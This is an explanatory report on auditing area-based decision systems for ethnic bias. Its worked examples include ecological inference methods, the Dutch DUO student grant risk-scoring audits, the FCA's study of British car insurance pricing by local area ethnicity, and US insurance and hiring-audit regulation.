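**Goodman's regression.** In 1953, Leo Goodman proposed assuming that each group has the same approval rate in every district. The districts' overall rates then differ only because their mix of groups differs. Raising group B's share from 20% to 80% lowers the overall rate by 30 points, so raising it from 0% to 100% would lower it by 50. This puts group A's approval rate at 100% and group B's at 50%.

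**Bounds.** In the same year, Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis showed how to calculate the limits without either assumption. The 100 people the lender refused in North could all be members of A or all members of B, so it approved between 700 and 800 members of A there. The 400 people it refused in South could include all 200 members of A or none of them, so it approved between 0 and 200 there. Across the town, it therefore approved between 700 and 1,000 members of A. It approved 1,500 people in total, which leaves 800 members of B if it approved 700 members of A, and 500 if it approved 1,000. The gap is between −10 and +50 points, and a negative gap means the lender approves group B more often.

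Goodman's estimate is at the top of that range, because it implies that the lender never refused a member of group A. Assuming that each group's approval rate is the same in every district can even produce impossible answers. If the lender approved 50% in South instead of 60%, the regression would put group A's approval rate at 103%. Such a figure shows that the rates vary between districts, but a figure below 100% doesn't prove that they are constant.

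Stronger segregation would narrow the range. If each district had 980 members of one group and 20 of the other, with the same approval rates, the gap could only be between 26 and 34 points. The range is widest in mixed areas, where area totals hardly distinguish the groups.

### Redrawing the boundaries

The estimates also depend on where the boundaries run. Suppose each district of the town consists of two quarters with 500 residents each.

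| Quarter | Group A | Group B | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-west | 450 | 50 | 430 |
| North-east | 350 | 150 | 470 |
| South-west | 150 | 350 | 270 |
| South-east | 50 | 450 | 330 |

These quarters combine to form the districts in the earlier calculations. But dividing the town into West and East instead gives approval rates of 70% in West, where 40% of applicants belong to group B, and 80% in East, where 60% do.

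| Areas the auditor uses | Gap if everyone has the area's rate | Gap from Goodman's regression | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| North and South | 18 | 50 | −10 to +50 |
| West and East | −2 | −50 | −50 to +50 |
| Four quarters | 16 | 40 | −10 to +46 |

The lender made the same decisions about the same people in all three rows. With the border running north to south, Goodman's regression estimates that the lender approves all of group B and half of group A, the exact reverse of the earlier result. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. It has a zoning part, as when a border moves, and a scale part, as when areas merge or split. In 1979 Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor grouped the 99 counties of Iowa in many ways and compared the share of Republican voters with the share of older residents. The correlations ranged from nearly −1 to nearly +1, depending on the grouping.

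The bounds are safer than the single estimates because they always contain the true gap if the totals are right. Splitting areas into smaller ones can narrow the bounds but never widen them. An auditor should therefore use the smallest areas with reliable figures, and choose them before looking at the decisions so that nobody can pick a map because it gives a small gap.

### The Dutch student grant audits

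Auditors examined one Dutch system first with area data and later with linked data on students' origins. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and DUO, the government agency that pays it, checked whether they really lived away. From 2012 to 2023 it used a formula that gave each student a risk score between 0 and 180. Vocational students, younger students and students living near their parents got higher scores. DUO's staff then used the scores to choose whom to check, usually with a home visit. In 2023 journalists reported that most of the students accused of misuse had a migration background, and DUO switched to random checks.

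DUO held no data on students' origins in this process. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), commissioned by the education ministry, therefore used the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood as a proxy for origin. It compared students in neighbourhoods where the share was at least 40%, about a quarter of the total, with all other students. Its test was an American rule of thumb, under which a step is suspect if one group's chance of selection is less than 80% of the other's.

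The score usually passed that test, but the staff's review failed it. In two random samples totalling 615 students, the formula gave a high score to 23% of students in low-migration neighbourhoods and 26% of those in high-migration ones, a ratio of 91%. For the staff's review, the ratio was 75%. PwC called bias "plausible" but said its data did not allow more certainty, because it had assumed that students resembled their neighbours.

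Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, has data on where residents and their parents were born. At DUO's request, it linked this data to DUO's records and returned only group counts, rounded to the nearest ten, with nothing on groups smaller than ten. The non-profit Algorithm Audit analysed the counts for DUO, and its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("preventing bias", 2024) follows students through each step. These are the figures for 2014.

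| Students | Number | Share of non-European origin |
|---|---|---|
| All who received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| High score | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Chosen by staff for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students of non-European origin were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high score and 6.2 times as likely to face a check. They were 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found no misuse. Staff widened the gap considerably, because among students with a high score they were 5.5 times as likely to choose those of non-European origin as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced and suggests that their instructions may explain part of the gap. For instance, staff skipped student houses, and PwC cites research that students without a migration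 background are over-represented there.

The linked data also show how the proxies worked. In 2014, 63.3% of students on the lowest vocational courses were of non-European origin, compared with 13.2% at universities. The share was over 40% among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% among those living more than 50 kilometres away. Age partly offset the effect of these two variables, because students over 25 were more often of non-European origin and the formula gave older students lower scores.

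### Why the area data missed the effect of the score

Ministerie van OCW's *Nto Brief Vervolgonderzoek CBS en Algorithm Audit naar controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a memo to the minister, says that the bias appeared stronger than PwC's audit had suggested, although the two audits' methods were not directly comparable.

Dilution could explain much of the difference. In 2014 about 28% of students of non-European origin got a high score, compared with 14% of all other students. Suppose students of non-European origin made up 40% of students in high-migration neighbourhoods and 16% elsewhere, which fits their 22% share overall. Then 19.6% of students in high-migration neighbourhoods would get a high score, compared with 16.2% elsewhere. The second rate is 83% of the first, so a formula that gives one group high scores twice as often would pass the 80% test when the auditor compares neighbourhoods.

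The linked audit has a sounder design. It covers everyone who received the grant on a given date, so it has no sampling error. The formula used only three facts, and Statistics Netherlands provided the origins of students for every combination of them. All students with the same combination got the same score, so the auditors didn't have to guess how scores varied within a group. Staff's choices could vary within a combination, so for these the office counted the students directly. Statistics Netherlands also published the tables, so other people can check the calculations.

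The design still has weaknesses. Rounding matters a lot for small groups, though it has little effect on figures for 42,800 students. In 2019 staff checked only about 60 students with a low score, so the reported ratio of 4.2 for that group is unreliable. The "non-European" category combines people with very different backgrounds, and the grandchildren of migrants count as Dutch. If DUO's process also singled out those grandchildren, the audit understates the ethnic gap.

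Measuring only one step can also be misleading. In 2019, students of non-European origin were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high score. The formula put students in an "unknown" category if it had no address for their parents, which was common for students who had themselves migrated, including refugees. But the children of migrants were still over-represented among the high scores, and staff checked students of non-European origin 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

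### Did the students misuse the grant more often?

Excessive checks can't fully explain the high share of non-European students among confirmed cases of misuse, although Algorithm Audit says they are the main cause. In the 2014 figures, about 60% of visits to students of non-European origin found misuse, compared with 17% of visits to other students. Checking a group more often finds more cases, but it does not by itself raise the share of visits that find one.

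The ministry's memo lists other possibilities, including more misuse in this group and bias among the outside inspectors who made the visits. There is some evidence for bias, since PwC found notes from a 2013 DUO team meeting that mentioned "a certain bias" in the inspectors' reports. The random samples from 2014 and 2017 included students regardless of their score, but they were too small to settle the matter. According to PwC, staff also reviewed the sampled students first and did no further checks on those they rated low-risk. The samples relied on home visits to establish misuse, so they could not rule out bias among the inspectors either. Linking data on origins showed who got checked, but it couldn't correct for doubtful records of what the checks found.

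### Looking for groups without any data on origin

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data from Statistics Netherlands. Their program starts with all students in one cluster, then repeatedly splits the cluster in which the outcome, here a high score, varies most, grouping students with similar characteristics. To avoid mistaking chance for bias, they formed the clusters from 80% of the students and tested the differences between them on the other 20%.

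The program found three clusters among the 214,599 students with a known risk category in 2014. In one cluster, 50% of students had a high score, compared with 19% and 3% in the others. Its members were more often vocational students and lived closer to their parents. The researchers used the linked tables only after the clustering. The tables showed that an estimated 41% of students in the high-scoring cluster were of non-European origin, compared with 17% and 10% in the others.

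The clusters matched the known disparity but could not have revealed it alone. A formula that gives vocational students higher scores will always produce a high-scoring cluster full of vocational students. Without the tables, an auditor would have had to suspect that the cluster was related to migration. Holstege and colleagues therefore describe the method as a starting point for experts.

The Dutch government apologised in March 2024, before the linked figures existed, and later announced a €61 million compensation plan. According to DataGuidance, the data protection authority found that DUO had based its criteria on "experience and common sense" without objective justification, and had selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. In November 2024 the cabinet decided to reverse every financial measure resulting from the risk-based checks since 2012, according to the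 education minister's letter to parliament (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2026).

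## Do area-based car insurance prices follow risk or ethnicity?

British car insurers don't record their customers' ethnicity, and the Equality Act forbids them to use it in setting prices. Two people of different ethnicities with the same address, car and driving record should get the same price. But insurers also charge by postcode, and drivers pay more in areas where more residents belong to ethnic minorities. Insurers say claims cost more in those areas. Researchers' estimates of the yearly gap range from £28 to about £300, mostly because they controlled for different factors.

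An early study by the data analysts Webber Phillips compared average prices in the UK's 125 postcode areas. It found extra premiums of up to £458 in multi-ethnic districts, according to Actuarial Post's *Response to ABI statement on Ethnic Penalty in Car Insurance*. The minority share of residents accounted for 60% of the variation in price, and the analysts concluded that neither crime nor the available claims data could explain it. Actuarial Post's *Car insurers deny ethnicity slur on pricing* reports that the Association of British Insurers (ABI) called the result a "statistical coincidence". A pattern this strong is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the areas were too large to show its cause. They have over half a million residents each on average, and big cities differ from the countryside in traffic, theft and repair costs as well as in ethnicity.

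### The same driver at different addresses

In the summer of 2021, researchers for the charity Citizens Advice collected 649 quotes for six invented customers in eight postcodes. They kept most details the same, including the car, job and no-claims history. In postcodes where more than half of residents were people of colour, the quotes were at least £280 a year higher than in mostly white ones. The average quote in one low-crime area with mostly minority residents was more than double that in a largely white area with much more crime.

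Changing the customer's name made no statistically significant difference to the price, according to Insurance Business' *Ethnicity penalty in the insurance market*. So insurers were responding to the address, and a white customer in the same postcode would also have paid the higher price.

Citizens Advice also checked crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density, and found that they could not account for the gap. However, the 649 quotes came from only eight postcodes, too few to separate the effects of those four factors and ethnic make-up. The charity called the research exploratory in *Discriminatory pricing*.

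The University of Bristol's *Driving up costs* found a smaller gap in 2024. Quotes in more ethnically diverse areas were about 20%, or £180, higher than in less diverse ones, even among areas with broadly comparable crime, collisions and deprivation.

Zafar's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* sets out two replies insurers make to such tests, following a similar exercise by BBC Verify. One is that an invented customer can set off fraud checks and so get a higher quote. That could inflate all the quotes, but it would not create a gap between areas unless the checks were stricter in some of them. The better reply is that an area's claims history depends on many things besides crime and accident counts, including local repair prices, road layout and the number of uninsured drivers. Outsiders can't check this because the claims records belong to the insurers.

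### What people in debt paid

Citizens Advice also looked at what its debt clients said they spent on car insurance. Among 18,000 clients in 2021, people of colour paid £250 a year more than white people. Hann, Lynn and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory Pricing*, repeated the analysis on some 15,000 clients from 2022. After controlling for age, gender and income, they estimated average costs of £864 for people of colour and £616 for white people. The gap was widest for Black clients, at £297. In 2024 the charity analysed data on 20,495 clients, also controlled for disability, and found a gap of £307.

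These studies record each person's ethnicity, but they include no claims, driving records or locations, and people who seek help with debt are not typical drivers. In the 2022 data, the charity's model explained only 20% of the variation in what people paid.

The quote test and the client survey also measure different things, though both give figures near £280. Citizens Advice estimated that 26% of people of colour in England live in areas like its expensive postcodes, compared with 2% of white people. If everyone in those areas paid £283 extra and prices were equal elsewhere, that 24-point difference would mean people of colour paid £68 more on average than white people. Location could explain more of the clients' gap if prices also rose with the minority share in other areas. The rest would have to come from differences between the people, such as their cars, jobs, mileage or past claims.

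### The regulator's study

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, had the data that the others lacked. In December 2025 it published a study by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*. The researchers started with 12.6 million yearly policy records from 2019 to early 2024, supplied by insurers with 57% of the market. They had 6.1 million left after removing cancelled policies, records with unusable cost figures and records from outside England and Wales.

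The records didn't include ethnicity either. Barakov and colleagues used each customer's postcode to look up the minority share of residents in the 2021 census, for areas of 1,000 to 3,000 people. They then fitted a mixed-effects regression, which estimates effects common to all policies and also gives each small area a baseline of its own:

log(premium) = 0.178 × minority share + 0.832 × log(expected claims cost) + 0.019 × urban + other controls + area baseline + error

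Expected claims cost is the insurer's forecast of what it will pay out on a policy. The model also controls for the customer's age group, the type of policy at each firm, how long the customer has held the policy and whether it renews automatically. It accounts for about 83% of the variation in the logarithm of the premium.

The gap for Luton was almost £300 without controls. With controls, £28 of the average £627 premium remained unexplained, compared with an imaginary area where everyone is white.

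| Place | Minority share | Average premium | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Milton Keynes | 19% | £455 | £12 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| Bristol | 22% | £515 | £14 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

Every figure in the last column comes from one coefficient, so the steady rise doesn't amount to seven separate findings. The figures work out at about 64p per percentage point of minority residents, whatever the local premium. But the coefficient of 0.178, from the *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity*, describes a percentage effect, which would be about £46 on Luton's own premium. Barakov and colleagues don't explain why this differs from the table's figure for Luton. Both amounts are far below £300, but the same coefficient implies that premiums in an area with only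 minority residents would be about 19% higher than in an all-white area with the same expected claims.

In *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, Reynolds, the FCA's interim director of insurance, gives the regulator's view that differences in risk overwhelmingly explain the differences in price. Reynolds adds that the FCA probably can't find out what causes the rest. Possible causes include motoring convictions, which forecasts may leave out, and the way insurers spread their fixed costs.

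The form of the equation could also produce part of the unexplained gap. If insurers add a flat £90 to expected claims, the logarithm of the price follows a curve, and a straight line fitted to it predicts too little for the most expensive areas. Since those areas tend to have more minority residents, the regression would attribute some of the shortfall to ethnicity. The FCA's model does not allow for such a curve.

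### Controlling for the insurers' own forecast

Insurers build their forecasts from facts about the driver, the car and the area. According to the annexes, expected claims cost rises strongly with an area's recorded crimes and its share of people on low incomes, both of which can correlate with ethnicity. Controlling for the forecast may therefore remove part of the effect the study set out to measure. Economists call a control variable that does this a "bad control".

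Suppose three insurers each cover the whole two-district town. All three forecast claims of 108 per resident in North and 152 in South. In North, their actual claims and their prices are also 108, but in South they differ.

| Insurer | Actual claims in South | Price in South | Price gap left after subtracting expected claims | Price gap left after subtracting actual claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
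| Accurate forecast | 152 | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast too high for South | 130 | 152 | 0 | 22 |
| Accurate forecast, extra margin in South | 152 | 162 | 10 | 10 |

Subtracting expected claims from the price reveals only the extra margin. The insurer that overestimates claims in South looks as fair as the accurate one, because its mistake is in both the price and the expected claims and cancels out. Subtracting actual claims also reveals the mistake.

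Neither comparison reveals a problem with the accurate insurer's prices. Those prices could still contain omitted-variable bias, but nobody can detect it without knowing which customers belong to which group.

The £28 is therefore best understood as an estimate of what insurers charge on top of their forecasts in more diverse areas. Citizens Advice had asked the FCA to measure whether profit margins vary with an area's ethnic make-up. The regression comes close to measuring this, but Barakov and colleagues had no data on operating costs, so they could not calculate profits.

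### Do actual claims match the forecasts?

Barakov and colleagues reply that actual claims broadly track expected ones. On average, insurers expected to pay more in claims than they recorded paying. This gap was roughly the same whatever an area's minority share, except in the tenth of areas with the highest shares, where it was slightly larger, mainly because of some extreme values. As a percentage of expected claims, the gap shrank as the minority share rose. It should have grown if insurers were inflating their forecasts for diverse areas.

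The reply is limited because the FCA couldn't rerun the regression with actual claims in place of expected ones. In the data, 53% of the values for actual claims were missing or zero, and the FCA often couldn't tell a true zero from a missing figure or a claim still waiting for payment. Zeros alone are normal in car insurance, since most drivers make no claim in a given year, and actuaries have standard models for such data.

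Barakov and colleagues also tried leaving out people who made no claims. Actual claims then rose faster than expected claims as the minority share increased, which suggests that individual claims cost more in diverse areas. But without those people, the analysis can't show whether drivers there claim more often.

Expected claims exceeded recorded claims by £124 on average, more than four times the £28 in dispute. Some of that difference may be claims that insurers hadn't yet paid, or expenses that they include in forecasts but not in claims. If insurers' records were less complete in some areas than in others, a bias of a few tens of pounds could easily go unnoticed. A bias of £200 or more in places like Luton is much less likely, because the difference would then have risen sharply with the minority share. The study is good evidence that most of the price gap follows claims, but weak evidence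 about whether the remainder is £28, zero or £80.

The sample adds other uncertainties. People from ethnic minorities make up 18.3% of the population in the census but an estimated 12.4% or so of the cleaned data, based on where customers lived. The FCA suggests that different rates of car ownership could explain this. The data also leave out anyone who saw a high quote and gave up driving or drove uninsured. Hann and colleagues cite polling in which people of colour were three times as likely as white people to have cancelled their car insurance in the past year.

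### Places and people

The study compares areas, so it can't show how much more a minority driver pays than a white driver. Inferring that from area figures would risk the ecological fallacy. Luton's gap of almost £300 therefore doesn't measure the same thing as the similar £307 figure from the survey of debt clients, which compares people.

Barakov and colleagues also call their analysis descriptive. It shows that expected claims are higher in diverse areas, but not why. The reason matters under British law, because an insurer whose prices disadvantage an ethnic group has to justify them or face a claim of indirect discrimination. Cook and Mendes da Costa (2023), in *What to do about discriminatory pricing?*, complained that the industry had offered theories, such as more on-street parking or a greater distance to the nearest mechanic, without testing them statistically. The FCA's study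 supports the claim that prices follow costs, but it doesn't test any of those theories or look for evidence of illegal discrimination at particular firms. The FCA had earlier asked major insurers how they avoided such discrimination, and their answers gave no sign that any were breaking the law.

### The American dispute

American insurers have defended their prices in the same way. In 2015 the Consumer Federation of America found that premiums were 70% higher on average in predominantly African-American neighbourhoods than elsewhere. According to ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, an industry association replied that rates were "color-blind and solely based on risk".

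ProPublica and Consumer Reports tested that claim in 2017 using more than 100,000 premiums from California, Illinois, Texas and Missouri. Julia Angwin of ProPublica told PBS that they compared areas where insurers had paid out similar amounts in claims. Some major insurers charged minority neighbourhoods up to 30% more than other areas with similar accident costs, according to ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*.

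By using claims, ProPublica avoided the problem of controlling for the insurers' own forecasts, but it then compared premiums for one hypothetical driver with claims from everyone in the area. The chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, attacked this in Insurance Journal's *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017). In the actuary's invented example, the hypothetical driver pays $200 in each of two ZIP codes. Average claims are $200 in one and $100 in the other, where most residents belong to minorities. Dividing the premium by the claims gives 1 and 2, so residents of the minority area seem to pay twice as much for their risk, although the insurer charges this driver the same in both places.

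The example shows that the ratio can mislead, but not that it distorted ProPublica's results. To explain those results, typical drivers in minority areas would have to differ from the hypothetical driver in a particular way, for instance by driving less or buying less cover. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that insurance regulators in California and Illinois also criticised the method. In Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite 'Errors' in Industry Criticism* (2017), ProPublica and Consumer Reports replied that critics faulted them for not using each insurer's losses by ZIP code, which the industry doesn't release. The actuary's objection doesn't apply to the FCA's study, because the FCA could compare each policy's price with the expected cost of that same policy.

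The Markup's findings on Michigan, where prices still followed race after the ban on ZIP codes, leave open whether those prices reflected risk. *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024) found no evidence that insurers explicitly charged more because of race, and it did not examine insurers' past losses. Heller, a critic of the reform quoted in The Markup's *Michigan's Fair and Reasonable Reforms Allowed Car Insurers to Charge More* (2024), said that civil rights activists had used "zip code" as a metaphor for discriminatory pricing by territory. A law that bans only ZIP codes lets insurers draw their territories some other way.

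## What should an audit of a system trained on aggregate data contain?

An audit has to cover every input that describes a place or an institution, the people those inputs affect, and the standard for judging the result. An audit that checks for only one input, such as ZIP codes, which Michigan banned, will miss any input that replaces it.

### Why "no personal data" doesn't settle the question

A developer who trains a model on crime rates, rents and exam results can often say truthfully that the dataset holds no personal data. That addresses privacy, or whether anyone could identify a person from the table. Fairness reviewers have to find out who loses when somebody acts on the table. The bank that closes its branch in South uses only two rows of figures, but most of the people who lose their branch belong to group B.

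The dataset usually can't show whether a decision affects groups equally, because the number of people from each group in each district is in a census and not in the training data. An auditor who looks only at the dataset will find nothing wrong either way. So the auditor has to add the make-up of each area's population and the decisions made there, which the developer may never have collected.

### What to record for each aggregate feature

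An outsider can check what a feature measures and whom it affects if the audit records five facts about it. The record for the crime rate in the two-district town might look like this.

| What to record | Example | What it helps an auditor find |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced it, and how | Town police, from residents' reports and patrols | Unequal reporting or patrolling |
| Unit of area | Districts of 1,000 residents | Results that would change with other borders |
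| Year | Offences recorded in 2025 | Figures older than the population they now describe |
| Key that joins it to decisions | Applicant's home address | Other district figures that the same key brings in |
| Reason for inclusion | Burglaries raise theft claims | A feature that is useful mainly because it reveals the group |

The reason for using each feature needs the most care. Improved accuracy is not enough, because a feature can improve accuracy by revealing people's group membership. If an insurer says that burglaries raise theft claims, an auditor can check this against the claims. A lender using the same burglary data would have to explain why burglaries in a district make its residents less likely to repay.

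The key matters because a lender that drops a district figure but keeps the address can still look up another one. The record should also list features that the company has removed or renamed, such as Earnest's college default rate and Experian's "Asian Heritage" type. The numbers in an embedding have no meaning on their own, so the developer can list the images or records that went into it and report how well the embedding predicts the protected attribute.

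### Six steps for auditing decisions about people in places

These records show what went into a model but not whether its decisions are fair. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, published in November 2026 by the statistician Gandhi Jafta and four co-authors, proposes a procedure for judging the decisions.

1. Declare who is comparable. The regulator, with experts and the people affected, lists the facts that may legitimately influence a decision and gives a reason for each. The auditor then subtracts the part of each fact that location explains.
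2. Declare how much spatial variation is legitimate. Refusals may cluster because a factory closed nearby, for example. The regulator decides how local such clusters may be in a system that still counts as fair.
3. Fit the spatial models without the outcomes. The auditor maps the protected group's share of residents and the local average of each relevant fact, but does not yet use the decisions. The decisions then can't influence who is compared with whom.
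4. Compute the disparity with its uncertainty. The auditor repeats the calculation for 1,000 plausible versions of those maps and uses a figure near the bottom of the resulting range, so that a system fails only if the disparity is large relative to the uncertainty.
5. Calibrate on the audited population. The auditor fits the declared fair system to this city, uses it to generate 499 sets of invented decisions, and checks whether the real disparity is larger than almost all of the invented ones.
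6. Report the result together with both declarations, the uncertainty and the range that a fair system would produce.

Subtracting the local average in the first step is open to dispute. Suppose savings average 9,000 in North and 5,000 in South. A resident of North with 10,000 and a resident of South with 6,000 then count as equals, because each has 1,000 more than the local average. A lender will object that 10,000 covers more missed pay cheques than 6,000 wherever the borrower lives. Jafta and colleagues reply that geography should not give anyone an advantage, though they accept that it may in flood insurance. A regulator who disagrees with them has to say so at this step.

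For the fourth step, the auditor links each person to the 20 most similar people and calculates

disparity = Σ *w* × |*π*₁ − *π*₂| × *Δ* ÷ Σ *w*

Here *w* is larger for pairs of people who are more alike, *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the protected group's population shares in the two people's areas, and *Δ* is 1 if only the person in the area with the higher share got the bad result and 0 otherwise.

Suppose everyone in the town is equally creditworthy, and a lender refuses 10% of applicants in North and 40% in South. About half of all pairs have one person from each district, and the shares differ by 0.6. The resident of South is the only one refused in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of those pairs, so the disparity is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.108. A lender that refused 25% in both districts would still score 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.25 × 0.75) = 0.056, because the resident of South would often be the only one refused by chance.

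Zero is therefore the wrong benchmark, and the right one varies from town to town. A limit of 0.08 would separate the two lenders here, but in a completely segregated town, the even-handed lender would score 0.094 and fail. In a town where group B made up 40% of one district and 60% of the other, the lender that refused four times as many people in one district would score 0.036 and pass.

### What the simulations found

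Nobody knows for certain whether a real lender's system is fair, so Jafta and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated cities of 800 residents, usually 500 at a time. In the main tests, bad outcomes also clustered in some areas for harmless reasons unrelated to the protected group. The system was fair in some cities, while in others it treated people worse the larger the protected group's share of their area, enough to roughly double the odds of refusal between North and South.

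| How the auditor judges each city | Group map and merit | Fair systems flagged | Unfair systems flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes that only merit affects outcomes | Known | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| Uses a threshold from cities without clusters | Known | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| Uses a threshold from cities without clusters | Estimated | 9.2% | 27.4% |
| Calibrates on the audited city | Known | 6.2% | 43.8% |
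| Calibrates on the audited city | Estimated | 3.4% | 22.4% |

The tests should flag about 5% of fair systems. Ignoring legitimate clusters triples that figure, and a borrowed threshold can quadruple it. In any one city, legitimate clusters may by chance overlap with the protected group's neighbourhoods or avoid them, so scores vary widely among fair cities. Increasing the sample from 400 to 1,600 residents per city reduced the share of fair systems flagged by the borrowed threshold only from 25.0% to 17.8%. Under the assumption that only merit matters, the share rose from 11.0% to 21.4%, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect that the assumption is false.

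Two of the cities illustrate the two kinds of mistake. City A's system was fair but scored 0.0468, above the borrowed threshold of 0.0441. A fair system in that city could easily reach 0.0508. City B's system was unfair but scored only 0.0405, below the borrowed threshold. A fair system there would rarely exceed 0.0396. Calibration gave the right answer for both. Jafta and colleagues chose these cities as illustrations, so the rates in the table are a better guide to how often calibration works.

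### What a clean verdict is worth

A real auditor has to estimate the maps, so the last row of the table is the realistic one, and it means that the audit misses almost four unfair systems in five. Suppose half of all systems are unfair to this degree. After a clean verdict, the chance that a system is unfair is

0.776 ÷ (0.776 + 0.966) = 45%

where 0.776 is the share of unfair systems that pass and 0.966 the share of fair ones. The audit has lowered the chance only from 50% to 45%. A company that advertised such a result as proof of fairness would be misleading its customers, and Jafta and colleagues themselves say that auditors should report it as weak evidence.

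Under the same assumption, 87% of the systems flagged by the calibrated threshold would be unfair, compared with 75% for the borrowed threshold. The calibrated threshold detects about a fifth fewer unfair systems, but it also wrongly flags fewer fair ones. If only one system in ten were unfair, just 42% of flagged systems would be unfair, so a regulator should treat a flag as grounds for a closer investigation.

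The detection rate is 43.8% when the auditor knows the true maps, and roughly half that when the auditor estimates them from individual records, because estimating them blurs the differences between areas. An auditor who also knew exactly how a fair system would behave in that city would catch 73.4%, but nobody has that information. Reliable census shares might bring a real audit closer to 43.8%, but the researchers did not test that. They ran the realistic version at only one city size and one degree of unfairness, so nobody knows how it would perform on a bank's hundreds of thousands of decisions. The invented cities also contain no discrimination between neighbours. If a lender refused members of group B and approved members of group A on the same street, the score would not change, because the formula compares areas.

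### What insurance regulators require

The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) forbids insurers to use outside data or models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected attributes. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) implements the act, at first for life insurers and since October 2025 for car and health insurers too. Its list of outside data includes "locations", purchasing habits and home ownership, so it covers much of the data that an audit of a system trained on aggregate data would examine.

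Insurers must keep an inventory of their outside data and models, with versions, purposes and outputs. They must explain any material change and describe how they choose suppliers, and they remain responsible for data they buy. An officer signs a yearly report of at most ten pages. The inventory must include a "detailed description" of each source, but the regulation doesn't mention the unit of area, the year or the key.

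Colorado insurers must also describe their tests for racial discrimination, which have to follow a method set by the regulator, but the regulator has never adopted one. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from this requirement for 2024 and 2025 only. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that a June 2026 version excuses life, car and health insurers until testing rules exist. Insurers therefore have to document their data but don't have to show the regulator any test results.

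The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, from 2023, describes one possible test. Life insurers would estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, then compare approvals and prices, controlling for no factors other than policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. If they found a statistically significant gap of 5 percentage points in approvals, or a price at least 5% above the average, they would test each variable.

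The draft works fairly well on the two-district town when the test uses true group membership. Under the unaware model, group B pays 143.2 on average, 10% above the overall average of 130, so the insurer would have to go on to test the variables. It would fit the model with and without group membership and find that including it lowers the extra charge for South from 44 to 20. After the correction for proxy effects, group B pays 136, or 4.6% above average, and testing would stop.

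But under the draft, a variable fails if its weight shows "any difference" between the two models, and a weight almost always changes when a model gains an input. Once an insurer crossed the 5% line, nearly every outside variable would fail. The five controls also leave out applicants' health and allow for no regional variation, much as the auditor in the simulations assumed that only merit mattered. Estimated race adds further errors, so *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* recommends treating such tests as a diagnostic tool and not as a definitive measure.

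In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers proposed a looser version, in which insurers would have more say over the controls and would compare people who had the same model output. The second change would defeat the purpose because, like controlling for insurers' own forecasts in the British study, it would hide any bias in the model itself.

New York's insurance regulator chose a more flexible approach than Colorado's rigid list of controls. Its Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, of July 2024, sets out a three-step assessment that insurers must document before they use outside data or AI in underwriting or pricing, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024). The steps follow the three stages of a disparate impact case. The regulator encourages insurers to support the assessment with figures but prescribes no statistical method. It doesn't expect them to collect data on race, and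 lets them infer it by "accepted statistical methodologies". However, each insurer decides which customers are comparable, so an outsider can't easily compare two insurers' results.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has had a working audit rule for longer than either state. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021*, employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it in the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law, in force since July 2023, as the first of its kind and notes that the audits measure only disparate impact, by race and gender.

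Such an audit compares results between groups but does not list the tool's inputs. If a tool marked down applicants with long commutes, the auditor might see a racial gap but would not learn that the address caused it. Averaging across jobs can also hide a gap completely. Suppose 500 members of each group apply for warehouse jobs and 500 for office jobs. If a tool picks 20% of group A and 50% of group B for the warehouse, then 50% of group A and 20% of group B for the office, it selects 35% of each group overall. Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study that found tools passing audits while discriminating by race and role, in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

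In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called New York City's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection agency had checked 32 companies and found little wrong, but the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations among the same companies, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Most of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the agency, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

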